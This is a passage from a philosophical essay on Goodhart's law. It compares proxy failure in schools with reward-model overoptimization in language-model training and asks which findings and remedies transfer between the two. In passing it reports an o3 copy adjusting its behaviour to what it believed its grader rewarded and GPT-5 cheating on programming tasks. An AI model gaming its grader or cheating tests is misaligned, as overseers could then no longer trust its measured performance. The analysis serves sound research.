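In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophical analysis, Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the decline may stop before U falls below its starting value. If the law guarantees 0.6 hours a day for untested subjects, the teacher in the example ends at 1.4 hours on tested subjects and 0.6 on untested ones. U is then −0.17, which is below the peak but above her starting value of −0.29, so optimizing the proxy has helped somewhat. With a guarantee of 0.4 hours, she ends at −0.45, below the start.

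The condition is too strong because it excludes any goal that has a worst possible value. If we score each division of the day by s1 × s2 instead of by logarithms, every division keeps its rank, but the scores go from 0.75 to 1 and then towards 0. The goal can no longer fall without limit, although the teacher's day is just as bad.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if no best state has every omitted attribute at its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds if the guarantee is below 1 hour, and Actual Balance holds if it is below half an hour.

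People can argue about whether Actual Balance holds for a particular school or reward model, for example whether a school with no time for untested subjects would be worse than the school as it is now. The condition doesn't determine how soon the decline begins, and Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run. The goal might even decline from the first step.

Neth also shows that the theorem about omitted attributes holds even when the rewarded attribute isn't good in itself but merely accompanied the goal, as test-taking skill accompanies knowledge. If the two compete for resources, maximizing the rewarded attribute still drives the goal to its minimum, so the model also covers some causal failures.

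### The angle between two rewards

In the examples so far, the rise and fall needed a goal with diminishing returns. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can also happen when both the goal and the proxy are simple weighted sums.

Karwowski and colleagues studied small environments in which a program moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. Each way of behaving gives a list of how often the program takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is the sum of each entry times its reward, which has the same form as f·a in Baker's model. The achievable lists together form a solid with flat faces. They measure how far a proxy is from the goal by the angle between the two rewards, after removing the parts that no behaviour can affect. An angle of zero means that the two rank all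 behaviours identically.

Optimization moves in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face of the feasible region, then continues along that face. Before then, the goal always rises if the angle between the proxy and goal directions is less than 90 degrees. Once optimization turns to follow the face, the goal may fall.

With a budget added to Baker's model, optimizing the measure can first raise the goal and then lower it. Suppose the goal weights two actions by f = (1, 2), the measure weights them by g = (2, 1), neither action can be negative, and the two can add up to at most 3. Starting from (0, 0), the fastest way to raise the measure leads to (2, 1), where the budget runs out. The goal there is 4 and the measure is 5. Replacing the second action with more of the first still raises the measure, so optimization continues to (3, 0). The measure is then 6, but the goal has dropped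 to 3, even though the angle between f and g is only 37 degrees.

To estimate how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. In each, they drew two reward functions at random and blended them to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models or schools.

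They also derived a rule for when to stop. The developer sets an upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below the sine of that limit times the proxy's length. In the example, g has length 2.24, and the gain falls from 2.24 to 0.71 at the turn. Dividing 0.71 by the length gives 0.316, the sine of 18.4 degrees, so a developer who thinks the angle could be larger than that stops at (2, 1), and one who is sure it is smaller carries on. The rule prevented every drop in their tests, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any goal within the limit would get worse, even if the actual goal would have kept improving.

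None of this assumes that the proxy was learned from data. A reward model could therefore produce a decline without misjudging unfamiliar answers, if the available answers force a trade-off between what it rewards and what people want.

### People who know the formula

Baker's equations also fit the applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, who distort their data to get a better prediction. The weights in the prediction formula are g, one over the cost parameter is b, and f is zero because the distortion doesn't change the real outcome.

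The model adds a statistician who expects this. In the earlier example, with a weight of 2 and a cost parameter of 4, a statistician who knows the cost parameter can subtract the one point that everyone gains and predict as accurately as before. But no applicant gains by stopping, because one who did would save the 0.5 spent on distortion and lose a point. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as a trap in which people waste effort on manipulation that fools nobody. The statistician doesn't bear the cost of that effort, so the weights are also larger than they would be if they accounted for everyone's costs.

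If the cost depends on the size of the distortion relative to the true value, applicants with larger values distort more. The statistician then has to reduce the weight instead of subtracting a constant. With the same numbers, the weight falls from 2 to about 1.46, because manipulation adds about 0.54, which restores the original 2.

Both corrections work because everyone faces the same known cost. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) considers cases where manipulation destroys information. It recommends making decisions less sensitive to the data than would seem best once the data are in. This uses each person's data less fully, but people manipulate less in response, so the data are more informative and the decisions are more accurate on balance. Fixed wages and early stopping work similarly, since each reduces the pressure on the proxy and gives up some of the gain a better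 proxy would allow.

### Noise, deception and detection

Where these models include noise, its effect differs from that of noise in a reward model. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employees dislike uncertain pay, which changes the best b in the first example to f·g/(|g|² + r × σ²), where r is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. If r × σ² is 1, the best b falls from 1 to 0.5. The error matters because the employer has to pay the employee for bearing the risk. A language model in training has no income at risk, and noise in the reward model does harm when the highest-scoring answers are the overrated ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that a suitable cost of manipulation could replace random error and lead to exactly the same incentives, so the strength of an employer's incentives can't show whether the employer faces random error or manipulation.

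These models also leave out deception. Baker's employer must know g, including the weight on any action that merely inflates the measure, to set the best b. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician knows what manipulation costs. By contrast, Chicago's school officials did not know which answer sheets staff had altered, and a user who reads that all the tests passed may not know that the program was written to fit a faulty test. To represent deception, a model would need actions that change only what the principal sees, and a principal who is unsure whether the agent has taken them.

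Deception also undermines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, their designer looks at the whole state of the world and rewards whichever attributes are then most valuable. In the table above, the designer would switch to rewarding warnings once detail and warnings reached 100 words each. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between checks, every round is an improvement. Neth objects that a designer who can measure every attribute and its value does not need a proxy.

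Neth suggests a less demanding version, in which the designer only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse, and stops when they get worse. Even that is difficult if the harm appears late or has several possible causes. A school might not learn that its pupils write badly until they reach university, and by then it could blame a change in the curriculum.

Statisticians usually test a prediction formula on data they held back, but Hennessy and Goodhart found that this test fails to detect the bias from manipulation. The held-back data date from before anyone knew the formula, so they are as free of manipulation as the rest. Testing a reward model on held-back comparisons has a similar weakness, since people made those comparisons before any training against the model's scores began.

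## Deciding whether different mechanisms defeat the shared regularity

Two failures belong to one regularity in a useful sense only if evidence about one is also evidence about the other. A formal model that fits both the teacher and the language model is not enough to show this. A straight line describes both a taxi fare, with its fixed charge and price per mile, and the length of a spring as weights pull on it, but studying springs teaches us nothing about taxi fares. For the teacher and the language model, evidence may carry over for some findings but not others.

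### The case for a single phenomenon

John and colleagues argue that the many versions of Goodhart's law describe one thing, which they call proxy failure. As with "market failure", the name means that the proxy diverges from the goal, not that it becomes useless. Their theory applies to any system in which a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, even if the regulator and agents aren't people. When peahens choose peacocks by their tails, for example, the peahens are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents, and the tail is a proxy for healthy offspring.

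They propose that pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that many causes affect the proxy without affecting the goal to the same degree. Their example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rats' tails alone. Killing rats produced tails and served the goal of having fewer rats. Sealing the drains might have served the goal without producing any tails. Some residents bred rats, which produced tails but worked against the goal. Rewarding the proxy is meant to encourage actions that help both the proxy and the goal, but it also encourages actions that raise the proxy alone, which are often easier.

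The rat breeders acted deliberately, but the theory doesn't require intent. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns have to race for them. One observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed is a proxy for health, but an infant that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival that has grown evenly. The young are born with exceptionally strong forearms, though none of them planned this. John and colleagues treat reinforcement, competition and natural selection as similar processes because each makes whatever produced the proxy more common. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning fit this description easily, with the possible answers as the agents.

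John and colleagues claim only that there is pressure for a proxy to diverge from its goal. Whether it does depends on what opposes that pressure. A peacock whose tail is too cumbersome will not survive, and a company may go bankrupt if its internal targets drift too far from what makes money. Some signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they indicate.

This caution makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a proxy diverges from its goal, the pressure explains it, and if it doesn't, a strong enough opposing force does. A fair test would require naming the opposing force in advance. The theory does this in one prediction, that failure should last longer where nothing selects among the regulators, as in some public institutions. John and colleagues also expect proxies to fail more often in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously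 tested this.

### Concessions and criticism

John and colleagues conceded in their article that existing formal theories tend to apply to one field each, that it is unclear how these theories relate, and that they did not know what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. The omitted-attribute model, for example, covers only cases in which uses compete for something limited. In their response to the 20 commentaries published with the article, they add that they had worried about overgeneralizing, and that by trying to explain everything they might explain nothing.

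They were reassured by the commentators, who came from more than six fields and supplied many further examples. This is weak support, because people in many fields would recognize the pattern just as easily if several unrelated mechanisms produced it.

One commentator, Tuomas Pernu, objected that the theory was not general enough because it borrows words such as "goal" and "agent" from human affairs. Whether something has failed then depends on whose goal counts. An addict's dopamine system is working as it should by its own standard, even if the addict's life is falling apart. Pernu suggested using control theory, the engineering of systems that keep adjusting to reach a set state. A controller acts on a target and relies on a signal about the target's condition. In proxy failure the target also adjusts itself to the controller, so two controllers form a loop. Pernu thinks we have to look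 at a wider system that contains both to decide which one controls the other.

John and colleagues welcomed the idea but disagreed about the wider system. A market can succeed at making a profit while selling people addictive products they would rather not want, and in that case the individuals' goals should arguably take priority. They also replied that a controller's set state is just a goal under another name. This seems right, since calling 20 degrees a thermostat's "target state" still leaves open who wanted it to be 20 degrees.

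Whether a proxy has failed depends on the chosen goal, which is a more serious problem in biology than in schools. The ecologist Peter Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible. A mate with a splendid tail serves that goal, because her sons will inherit the tail and attract mates, so there is no failure. John and colleagues accepted this perspective as valid but replied that proxy failure is always relative to the choice of regulator, goal and agent. For Chicago's schools and for reward models, we roughly know the regulator and its goal. Anyone applying the theory should still fix the goal before looking at the results, because otherwise they could create or remove a failure by redescribing the goal.

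Pernu's picture of two controllers fits the Chicago teachers well, but it doesn't fit best-of-n, because the answers there don't adjust to anything. John and colleagues recognize a similar difference in an appendix on Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. They describe regressional and extremal failure as problems of inference, which become proxy failures in their sense once somebody acts on the mistake. They regard causal and adversarial failure as functionally equivalent, because the two differ only in how the proxy gets optimized. The appendix fits all four types into the theory by setting aside differences that may matter for other purposes.

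Garrabrant takes the opposite view in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, writing that Goodhart's law "is not a single phenomenon". He distinguishes the four mechanisms partly to treat them, and he suggests different remedies for each. He considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind the original law. If so, the experience of central banks is evidence mainly about agents who respond to a policy, not about measurement error.

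John and colleagues accept that the physical causes vary from case to case, and Garrabrant accepts that all four mechanisms break proxies under optimization. They disagree about whether the shared pattern is specific enough to be useful.

### Whether one law can hold across many mechanisms

Philosophers have argued about a similar question since the 1970s, mostly in connection with psychology. Some sciences reduce neatly to others. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of a cooks' law that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemistry explains this law by identifying each of its terms with one chemical counterpart: baking soda with a single compound, sourness with hydrogen ions and the bubbles with carbon dioxide.

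Fodor (1974) denied that every science must reduce to physics in this way, even if everything it studies is physical. One of his examples is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, shells or entries in a bank's records, which have no interesting physical property in common. A law about money could still be true, because it concerns money's role in exchange. Philosophers call it multiple realization when many different physical things can fill the same role.

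Fodor's argument defeats the simplest objection to a shared Goodhart's law. One law could cover both the teacher and the language model even though the teacher uses an eraser and the model's parameters change through training. However, the argument shows only that such a law is possible. The evidence for Gresham's law is what people do with money, and a shared law about proxies would need its own evidence.

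Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticizes the widely accepted argument that multiple realization refutes the view that physics can explain everything the higher-level sciences explain. The comparison between schools and language models doesn't depend on who is right, because we could have a complete explanation of how one teacher altered one answer sheet and still want to know whether a general law covers it.

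A better objection uses jade, an example the philosopher Jaegwon Kim made well known. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in composition. Suppose a geologist tests fifty pieces of jade that all happen to be jadeite, and finds that they are about 3.3 times as dense as water. She cannot conclude that all jade has that density, because nephrite's is closer to 3.0. The shared name does not make her fifty pieces evidence about nephrite.

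If "Goodhart's law", like "jade", is one name for different things, a finding about one mechanism may not apply to another. Cheating in Chicago's weaker classes rose when the city attached penalties to low scores. That is evidence about people who have something to lose, and it doesn't apply to best-of-n, where the answers exist before anyone scores them.

But the geologist could conclude that all jade sinks in water, since both minerals are far denser than water. So evidence about one mineral also applies to the other, but only for properties that depend on what the two share. We can apply the same test to each claim that people make in the name of Goodhart's law.

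### Why different systems sometimes behave alike

The philosopher Robert Batterman has looked to physics to explain why systems with different parts can behave in the same way. Very different fluids, and even magnets, follow the same patterns near their critical temperatures. Physicists call this universality and explain it by showing which microscopic details don't affect the patterns.

Test scores are a simpler case in which the details hardly matter. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a pupil has an even chance of getting each one right. If she could take many such tests, her totals would form a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 5. If an examiner instead gave each answer a mark between 0 and 1, with every mark equally likely, her totals would still form a bell-shaped curve, but with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The way each question is marked affects the curve almost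 only through the average and variance of the marks.

This is why the regressional formula can apply to both schools and reward models. When the goal and the error are independent and normal, only their variances matter, so a dog barking outside a classroom can have the same effect as a reward model's slight preference for certain phrases. The similarity ends if one enormous error can outweigh all the others, as with heavy-tailed error, because the total error is then no longer close to normal and its source matters again.

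John and colleagues don't offer an explanation of this kind for proxy failure as a whole. They give conditions under which the pressure arises, but they don't show that the agents' ability to plan makes no difference. Another commentator, Jonathan Bartlett, objected that it does, because a person can choose an action for a result she expects, whereas natural selection can only favour what already works. John and colleagues replied that they meant the two processes were functionally equivalent, not identical.

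The difference in mechanism doesn't matter for many purposes, but it affects how quickly a measure can fail. A teacher who has never cheated can alter answer sheets the first time the scores matter. A language model that doesn't represent its grader has to produce the rewarded behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it. Developers who monitor a measure during training may therefore see this kind of failure develop. A school board that tries out a new test without penalties may see nothing wrong, because teachers have no reason to cheat until the penalties begin.

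### How finely to divide mechanisms

Splitting a kind whenever its members work by different mechanisms, as the lesson of jade might suggest, would divide kinds too finely. It would put schools and language models under separate laws, but it would also require a separate Goodhart's law for each way a Chicago teacher may have cheated, such as altering answer sheets, reading the answers aloud or getting the questions in advance.

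The philosopher Carl Craver has pointed out that mechanisms can't settle such questions alone, because how we describe a mechanism depends partly on what we want to explain. In broad terms, the three teachers all raised scores without teaching anything, but in enough detail even two teachers with erasers differ. It is sensible to stop splitting mechanisms when a further difference wouldn't change the answer to the question at hand. Someone estimating how much the scores overstate learning can treat the three teachers alike, but someone deciding whether to lock up the question papers has to separate out the third, the only one a lock would stop.

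So whether schools and language models share a regularity depends on which version of Goodhart's law is meant. Three claims are commonly called by that name: that a proxy overstates the goal among the cases it selects, that more optimization eventually harms the goal, and that a remedy that works for one failure will work for another.

### Whether the proxy overstates the goal

One version of the overstatement claim is always true. If you choose the top tenth of any group by a proxy, their average on the goal can't be higher than that of the tenth that score best on the goal itself. This holds for schools, answers and peacocks, whatever the source of the error. But it tells us almost nothing, because it means only that selecting by an imperfect proxy can't beat selecting with perfect knowledge of the goal.

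The more useful version is that the selected cases will turn out worse than their scores suggest. This needs a condition. Write the proxy as the goal plus an error, each with an average of zero, and suppose that the two are jointly normal. The expected error of a case with a given score is then:

expected error = proxy × (Var(error) + Cov) / Var(proxy)

Here Cov is the covariance of the goal and the error. The proxy overstates the goal among high scorers only if Var(error) + Cov is positive. This always holds when the error is independent of the goal, since Cov is then zero, but it can fail if the measure compresses the differences between good and bad cases. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.4, the proxy's variance is 0.45, and a score of 2 comes with an expected error of −0.67. The expected goal is then about 2.67, so the score understates it. An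 easy test can understate the ability of excellent pupils in this way, because they can't get more than full marks however much they know.

There is evidence of overstatement in both domains. North Carolina's improving schools and Medicare's penalized hospitals moved back towards the average, and the proxy scores of Gao's reward models rose faster than the gold reward from early on. Neither result depended on anyone's intentions. Deliberate gaming usually adds to the overstatement, as the retests in Chicago showed. The claim that overstatement occurs is like the claim that jade sinks, which is true of both jadeite and nephrite, so different mechanisms don't defeat it.

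The size of the overstatement, however, depends on how much of the variance in the scores is error. Knowing that share for a set of schools would not let anyone work it out for a reward model.

### Whether more optimization eventually harms the goal

An imperfect proxy alone does not explain why stricter selection would harm the goal, since the goal keeps rising with selection when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent. In reward models, the harm most likely occurs because training finds unfamiliar answers that the proxy overrates. In schools, the most likely cause is that work on tested subjects takes time from others that matter as much. These are different mechanisms, and each requires its own conditions.

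The evidence for the shared regularity is also much stronger for reward models than for organizations. Researchers have measured the gold reward at many strengths of optimization and seen it rise and then fall. None of the studies of schools, training centres or sales teams described here raised the pressure step by step and measured the goal each time. Some organizational cases, such as the teacher who changes students' answer sheets, don't fit the regularity because the goal doesn't fall.

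Harm in organizations may not even rise and fall with the strength of the incentive. In Hanoi, according to John and colleagues, the rat population surged after the reward programme ended, because breeders released the rats that were now worthless to them. Stopping the optimization of a model does no comparable damage, and developers who find that training has gone too far can return to an earlier saved copy.

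The word "eventually" also makes the law hard to test. If a bonus scheme has improved schools for ten years, a defender of the law can still say that the harm has yet to come. The law needs to specify either when the harm should appear or conditions under which it must. Neth's Actual Balance is one such condition, and it could hold in either domain.

The two domains therefore share a conditional law about harm, but the unconditional claim that more optimization eventually harms the goal isn't established as a law in either. Organizations also change their measures, as the Department of Labor did with cost per trainee, and some may stop optimizing before the point where it would cause harm.

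### Whether the same remedy works

The claim about remedies depends most on the mechanism. In their response, John and colleagues distinguish closed proxy failure, in which optimizing the proxy makes it worse, from open proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor for some other reason. They point out that the two can call for opposite responses. Relying more on a weak proxy may still help if nobody is distorting it, but it will make things worse if people are distorting the proxy because it matters.

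One of their cases shows how easy it is to confuse open and closed failures. Psychologists often use test scores as measures of a trait without enough evidence that the tests measure it. This failure is open if the trait is just hard to measure, but closed if journals favour simple scores and researchers who want to publish therefore drop the difficult work of checking what the scores mean.

Garrabrant's remedies in *Goodhart Taxonomy* provide a sharper test because he proposed each for one mechanism. The table applies four of them to every mechanism.

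| Remedy | Luck in the score | Unfamiliar cases | A route that misses the goal | An agent who knows the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure again with independent error | Gives a fair estimate | Helps if the second measure is sound there | Helps if the route doesn't raise both measures | Helps until the agent can influence both |
| Choose a high score but not an extreme one | Gives up some of the gain | Helps | Limits how far the route goes | Does little, since the agent can aim for the permitted range |
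| Select among existing cases instead of raising the score | No effect | No effect | Removes the failure | Helps only if the agent doesn't expect the selection |
| Keep the measure secret | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless people are taking that route because they know the measure | Helps while the secret lasts |

The mechanisms differ most clearly in how they respond to secrecy. In the earlier example of 100 equally good schools, the top ten averaged 77 points one year and 70 the next because of luck. If the education department had kept the ranking secret, the results would have been the same. But if the top schools had reached 77 by drilling pupils on the announced questions, secrecy would have prevented much of the drilling.

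The wrong remedy can also make results worse. Choosing moderately is good advice if extreme scores are untrustworthy. But if the only problem is normally distributed error with the same variance as the goal, the best of a thousand options by proxy has an average goal value of about 2.3, while a random choice from the top tenth averages about 1.2. Choosing moderately would then give up almost half of the available gain without preventing any harm.

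Of the remedies, measuring again comes closest to working everywhere, but it depends on the second measure's errors being independent of the first's. Suppose that the goal and the errors of both measures each have a variance of 1, and an option scores 4 on the first measure. Its expected goal value is 2. If the errors are independent, its expected score on the second measure is also 2, which reveals the whole overstatement. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected second score is 3, which reveals only half of it. A flu outbreak may affect both of two tests taken in the same week, and two reward models trained on the same people's comparisons may share those people's mistakes.

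A reward model that developers hold back from training stays informative for longer because training never favours its errors, not because its scores are secret. Telling the language model about those scores would change nothing, unless its outputs depend on information about its grader. In reinforcement learning, developers can't hide a reward from the process that uses it, since every update favours whatever scored well.

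Some language models do act on information about their grader. The late copy of o3 behaved very differently depending on what it believed the grader would reward, so withholding information about the grader might help with that model, as long as it couldn't guess the answer. Which remedy works therefore depends on the mechanism, not on whether an organization or a machine is involved. Secrecy is useless when a school's score is due to luck, but it may help with a language model that follows its grader. Garrabrant doubts that it would work for long against a far more intelligent adversary.

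Secrecy also stops people in organizations from working towards a standard, because they don't know what it is. A training centre that doesn't know whether the government wants quick placements or lasting careers can't easily serve either aim. David Haig, a commentator on proxy failure, saw an advantage in secrecy, because people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge them. That may be true of painters, but it doesn't help a training centre decide which aim to serve.

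Similarly, appeals to shared purpose can work only on agents that respond to reasons or instructions. Several commentators recommended such appeals, and one described an experiment in which participants stopped gaming once the instructions were clear and the procedure fair. But John and colleagues note that in most nonhuman cases it makes no sense to speak of an agent that cares about the regulator's goal. Clear instructions did reduce GPT-5's cheating on some programming problems, but they will not remove an error from a reward model.

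### How to carry a finding from one domain to the other

No general answer covers every claim, so anyone who wants to use a finding about schools to understand reward models, or the reverse, needs a way to check that particular inference. In the philosophy of analogy, Mary Hesse separated the similarities between two systems from the causal relations within each, since similarities are of little use if they have nothing to do with the result. Paul Bartha required an analogical argument to state how the known features of the first system are connected with the feature one hopes to find in the second. These ideas suggest the following steps.

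1. State the finding narrowly, including the proxy, the goal, the kind of pressure and what happened.
2. Write down each cause or assumption that the finding depended on.
3. Mark each of these as present, absent or unknown in the new domain.
4. For each absent one, ask whether the result could have occurred without it. If it could not, stop.
5. Test the unknown ones, starting with those most likely to differ.
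6. Carry over the direction of the effect, and then measure in the new domain whatever determines its size.

If researchers had to fully understand a new domain before borrowing a finding, they would have no need to borrow it. Daniel Steel, who has written on extrapolation in biology and social science, answers that it can be enough to compare the two systems at the stages where they are likely to differ. If several early causes all act through one later stage, comparing the systems at that stage may make it unnecessary to check the earlier ones.

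### An inference that passes

Kane and Staiger found that the smallest schools in North Carolina had about the same average gain as the largest but were far more likely to be listed among those with the greatest gains. One might infer that best-of-n, which picks the top answers by reward, will favour the kinds of answer on which the reward model is least reliable.

The finding depended on four conditions: the scores contained error, the spread of that error differed between groups, the groups were about equally good on average, and the state selected by score. Best-of-n also selects by score, and reward models make errors. It is not known whether the spread of these errors differs between unusual and ordinary answers. A difference is plausible, because a reward model has learned from fewer comparisons of unusual answers. It is also not known whether unusual answers are as good on average.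 None of the four conditions is known to fail for reward models. School size matters only through its effect on the spread of errors, so the two domains can be compared on that spread.

A researcher can test whether a reward model's errors vary more on unusual answers by grouping unselected answers by how closely they resemble the training comparisons, then calculating the spread of the difference between proxy and gold scores in each group. Suppose gold scores have a variance of 1 in both groups, one answer in ten is unusual, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for unusual answers and 0.5 for ordinary ones. Unusual answers would make up about 79% of the top 1% by proxy score. If they scored one point lower on average, they would still make up about 45%.

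The same remedy applies to reward models. If both groups in this example have the same average, an ordinary answer's expected goal value is 0.8 times its score, and an unusual answer's is only 0.2 times its score. Developers could multiply the scores by these shares before ranking the answers. An unusual answer would then need a score above 8 to beat an ordinary answer with a score of 2. Kane and Staiger's weighted averages reduce the influence of noisy school results for the same reason.

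The inference would fail if the measured spreads were about equal, or if the unusual answers were so much worse that they rarely scored well. It also leaves out any systematic tendency of the reward model to overrate unusual answers. We can't detect such a tendency from schools' random errors, and if it exists, the correction will be too small.

### An inference that fails

Suppose an education official reads that the gold reward in Gao's experiment peaks and then falls as optimization increases, and infers that there must be a bonus size beyond which pupils learn less.

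The experimental result depended on three conditions. The proxy had learned from a limited set of comparisons, training moved the language model towards answers unlike those in the set, and the proxy gave some of those answers high scores although they were worse. A school test does not learn from comparisons, but it also covers only part of what pupils should know, and a large bonus may lead teachers to try unfamiliar methods. The two cases are similar enough so far to continue the comparison.

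The last link is the problem. In the experiment, the goal fell because higher-scoring answers replaced better ones. A teacher who responds to a larger bonus by altering more answer sheets isn't replacing any teaching, so learning stays the same, and one who works longer hours may improve it. Learning falls only if the bonus takes time or attention from something more valuable, and Gao's experiment provides no evidence about how teachers divide their time.

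The two cases don't share a scale either. The experiment measured pressure by KL divergence, whereas the pressure on the official is a bonus in dollars, and no formula converts one into the other. Even if learning peaks at some bonus, we can't tell from the fitted curves whether that bonus is $500 or $50,000.

The official could still look directly for a peak in learning. Similar schools could offer bonuses of several sizes, and researchers could measure learning in each with a test that carries no rewards and also covers the subjects the rewarded test omits. Any evidence that learning rises and then falls would then come from the schools themselves.
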